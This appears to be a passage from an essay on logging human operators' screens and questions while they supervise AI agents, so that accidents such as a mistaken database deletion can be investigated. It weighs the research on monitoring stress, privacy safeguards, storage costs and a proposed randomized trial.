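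Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, analysed more data, from 94 independent samples and 23,461 people. They too found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress. The two analyses draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, suggests that the average effects may be small because opposing effects cancel out. Individual studies sometimes find a benefit. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, a survey of 223 employees in China, links monitoring to better performance, but a survey like this cannot show which caused the other.

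The lack of any gain in performance matters little for an investigation log, since its purpose is to explain accidents. The stress is a drawback, but Siegel and colleagues' analysis suggests how to limit it. Monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback on their results, and −0.02 where it did not. A log that stays closed unless something goes wrong is more like a system without feedback. However, these figures compare different studies, and workplaces that give constant feedback may be stressful for other reasons.

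Laboratory studies found that monitoring had no effect on stress, while workplace studies found a correlation of 0.16 between the two. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratories probably understate the harm. This is plausible, because a student who puts pegs in a box for five minutes does not risk losing a job. But most of the workplace studies did not assign monitoring at random, so the correlation may partly reflect employers monitoring stressful jobs more closely.

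*The algorithmic management paradox*, a review from 2026, argues that monitoring reduces workers' sense of autonomy less when its purpose is to help them improve and when it does not lead automatically to discipline. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, found better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. Siegel and colleagues tried to test whether the stated purpose matters, but had too few studies of monitoring for employees' own benefit to assess its effect on stress or satisfaction. A promise not to punish people is worth making for its own sake, but a company should not count on it to remove the stress of being monitored.

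### Whether operators would ask fewer questions

These studies mostly measured output, but an investigator is more interested in what operators type. In the furniture shop, the best evidence of what the operator believed was her question about whether db-7 was the test copy. If she had thought her manager would read it, she might have asked a colleague aloud, used a chatbot on her own phone, or approved the deletion without asking anyone.

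No study in the main results of either meta-analysis addresses this directly, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring* cites research linking supervisors' monitoring to less knowledge sharing between employees. It also cites research linking interactive monitoring, where supervisors talk with their staff about the work, to employees asking for more feedback, but a silent log is closer to the monitoring linked to less knowledge sharing.

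Cockpit voice recorders offer some reassurance, because pilots still talk when they know they are being recorded. In 1988 the crew of Delta flight 1141 joked about flight attendants' dating habits before take-off "so that we can get it on the recorder" in case they crashed. They then failed to set the wing flaps and crashed. The release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress responded with the law that now stops the NTSB from publishing such recordings. The reassurance may not extend to a lone operator, who does not have to type anything, whereas pilots have to speak to each other to fly.

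Even a partial loss of questions would weaken the evidence. In the previous section's example, the operator's question raised the probability of a false belief from 0.5 to about 0.91. Suppose that logging makes confused operators ask only 6% of the time instead of 30%, because they have the most to be embarrassed about, while those who click out of habit still ask 3% of the time. The same question would then raise the probability only to 0.67, and confused operators would ask nothing 94% of the time.

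Operators might also ask questions for show. Someone who knows that a typed question looks diligent could send "is this safe?" before every approval and ignore the answers. These questions would add text to the shop's logs but make them weaker evidence of what operators understood.

Losing operators' questions would harm safety more than it would harm the investigation. An operator who asks about db-7 gives the system a chance to correct her before the deletion, so logging that discouraged such questions could cause some of the accidents it was meant to explain.

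### Safeguards and how they fail

A short overwriting buffer is the simplest protection. The system records continuously, deletes everything after a fixed time, and saves a copy only if there is an incident. Most recordings are then deleted before anyone can look at them. But somebody has to recognize the incident in time. The Air Canada crew's voice recorder overwrote its recording of the San Francisco approach before anyone saved it, and mistakes made with AI agents may take much longer to surface. If an agent corrupts a backup in March and the company first needs the backup in July, a 30-day buffer will already have deleted the record. The person who decides what counts as an incident also has a good deal of power over which records are kept, which is a particular problem if a record would embarrass them.

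Splitting access stops a manager from opening the record alone. The company encrypts it and divides the key between, say, itself, a staff representative and an outside investigator, so that any two of them can open it together. Adi Shamir described a way to do this in 1979. Treat the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and give each party one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. A single point is consistent with every possible height, so one party alone learns nothing. (Real systems do the same calculation with whole numbers in a finite range.)

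Although the mathematics is sound, the three parties who hold the shares may be unreliable. Two can collude, or one can delay an urgent inquiry by refusing to cooperate. A court can order all three to hand over their shares. Once they have opened the record, the scheme does not prevent any of them from keeping a copy.

Keeping faces out of recordings protects operators' anonymity least where few people work. If the water company had one operator on duty at 02:14, anyone with the staff rota could identify her from the time alone. Hands, voices and typing habits can also identify people. Leaving out faces also prevents investigators from seeing where an operator was looking.

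A ban on disciplinary use addresses what operators fear most, but it binds only those who agreed to it or whom the law covers. It would not have kept the footage of the Tempe driver from prosecutors. A ban is also hard to enforce within a company, because a manager who has seen an operator's hurried approvals can start checking the operator's timekeeping and dismiss her for lateness instead. An absolute ban would also protect an employee who destroyed data on purpose, so most companies would want an exception for deliberate harm. Someone would then have to decide whether each case falls within the exception.

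Companies can also log everyone who opens the record. This discourages casual browsing if someone other than the administrators being logged reads the entries. It cannot detect someone photographing a screen. It would not have helped with the UPS spectrograms either, because the NTSB's staff were authorized to hear the recording and published the pictures on purpose.

A company can combine these measures to cover some of their gaps. For instance, a split key makes a disciplinary ban easier to enforce because a manager needs the staff representative's help to see the record. Even combined, the measures don't protect the record from a court order, so a company should tell its operators that it cannot promise complete confidentiality.

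### What the records would cost

Storage is cheap if the company records decisions rather than whole shifts. If an operator handles 500 approvals a day and each record takes up 20 kilobytes, enough for a 300-word summary, the exact command, recent alerts and some of the conversation, the records take up 10 megabytes a day, or 2.5 gigabytes over 250 working days. Screen video recorded at one megabit per second for eight hours takes up 3.6 gigabytes a day, more than a year of approvals, and 900 gigabytes over the same 250 days.

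| What the company keeps for one operator | Per day | Per year | Monthly cost of storing a year's records, at an illustrative 2 cents per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 approvals as text | 10 MB | 2.5 GB | $0.05 |
| The same, with a 200 kB screenshot of each | 110 MB | 27.5 GB | $0.55 |
| Eight hours of screen video | 3.6 GB | 900 GB | $18 |

Recorders for aircraft cost far more. The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Interim Report* (2025) lists prices for light aircraft from $3,000 for a light data recording unit to $60,000 for a flight data recorder. An owner who wants to analyze the data regularly also has to pay for software, readout tools, and an analysis service or a dedicated employee. Some of the price difference between recorders comes from protection against impact and fire, which an office log does not need if the company keeps a copy elsewhere.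 The aviation figures are a better guide to the cost of using the data, which companies tend to overlook.

If the furniture shop reviewed 1% of an operator's approvals, at three minutes each, it would spend 15 minutes a day, or about 62 hours a year. At $50 an hour, that is more than $3,000 per operator, thousands of times the cost of storing the text. Reviewing a full day's approvals after an incident, at a minute each, would take a little over eight hours. A company can save most of the money by opening records only after an incident, which also gives its operators more privacy. But it will miss patterns that might have been warning signs, as Uber did when its managers rarely watched their footage.

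The security risk is harder to estimate. A record of what operators saw will contain customers' details, passwords used in commands, and business plans pasted into chats. The FAA committee regards the misuse of recorded data as a cybersecurity threat to investigations. The log might be the most convenient target for attackers on a company's network, because it gathers information that is otherwise spread across many systems. Lawyers in an unrelated dispute could also demand parts of the log, and they can ask for more if the company keeps it longer.

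Filters can remove confidential content before the system stores it, but they may also remove evidence. A filter that hides server names would have deleted "db-7". It is better to replace each sensitive item with a consistent label and keep the list of real names separately. An investigator can then see that the operator asked about the same server the agent deleted. A hospital would still need to protect the remaining text, since a rare illness and a date may be enough to identify a patient.

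### A trial of interface records

Investigators say that interface records help, but this does not show that the records lead them to better conclusions. A randomized trial could test this with simulated incidents whose causes the researchers already know.

Operators would supervise an AI agent in a simulator. In some sessions the researchers would leave an important fact off the screen. In others they would display it where people tend to miss it, word it ambiguously, or disable the Stop button. As in the freeze-probe method, the simulation would stop right after the critical decision and the operators would state what they believed. Their answers would be imperfect, but much closer to the truth than anything an investigator normally has.

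The researchers would then prepare three versions of the file on each incident: the complete machine log alone, the log with the interface record, and the log and interface record plus video and gaze data. Each investigator would receive one version at random and never see the same incident twice. Each would assign probabilities to the possible explanations and recommend a remedy.

A Brier score can measure how good those probabilities are. Each explanation counts as 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the investigator's probabilities. With four explanations, an investigator who gives 0.7 to the right one and 0.1 to each of the others scores 0.12. One who gives 0.25 to each scores 0.75, and one who is certain of a wrong explanation scores 2. Lower scores are better, so an investigator scores worse if a richer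 record makes them more confident but no more accurate.

If investigators identify the right explanation 40% of the time from the machine log, researchers would need about 95 judgments of each version to detect a rise to 60%. This assumes the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference). Thirty incidents, with four investigators judging each of the three versions, would give 120 judgments per version. Sixty investigators could do this by taking six files each. The extra judgments help because judgments about the same incident, or by the same person, are not fully independent.

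The recommended remedies matter more than the scores. If investigators with only the machine log proposed fixing the screen as often as those who had seen the interface record, that record would be hard to justify. If video and gaze data improved neither the explanations nor the remedies, the case for filming operators in this kind of work would be weak. The trial should also include incidents where the operator did nothing wrong, to test whether more footage of operators makes investigators more likely to blame them.

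A simulator cannot show whether operators would ask fewer questions over months of real work. To find out, a company could randomly assign teams to different rules about who may read their questions, such as their managers or only an outside investigator, and compare how many questions each team asks per hundred approvals. It could not include a team with no logging, because that team's typed questions would go uncounted, but it could have the software count one team's questions without storing the text, and tell that team so.
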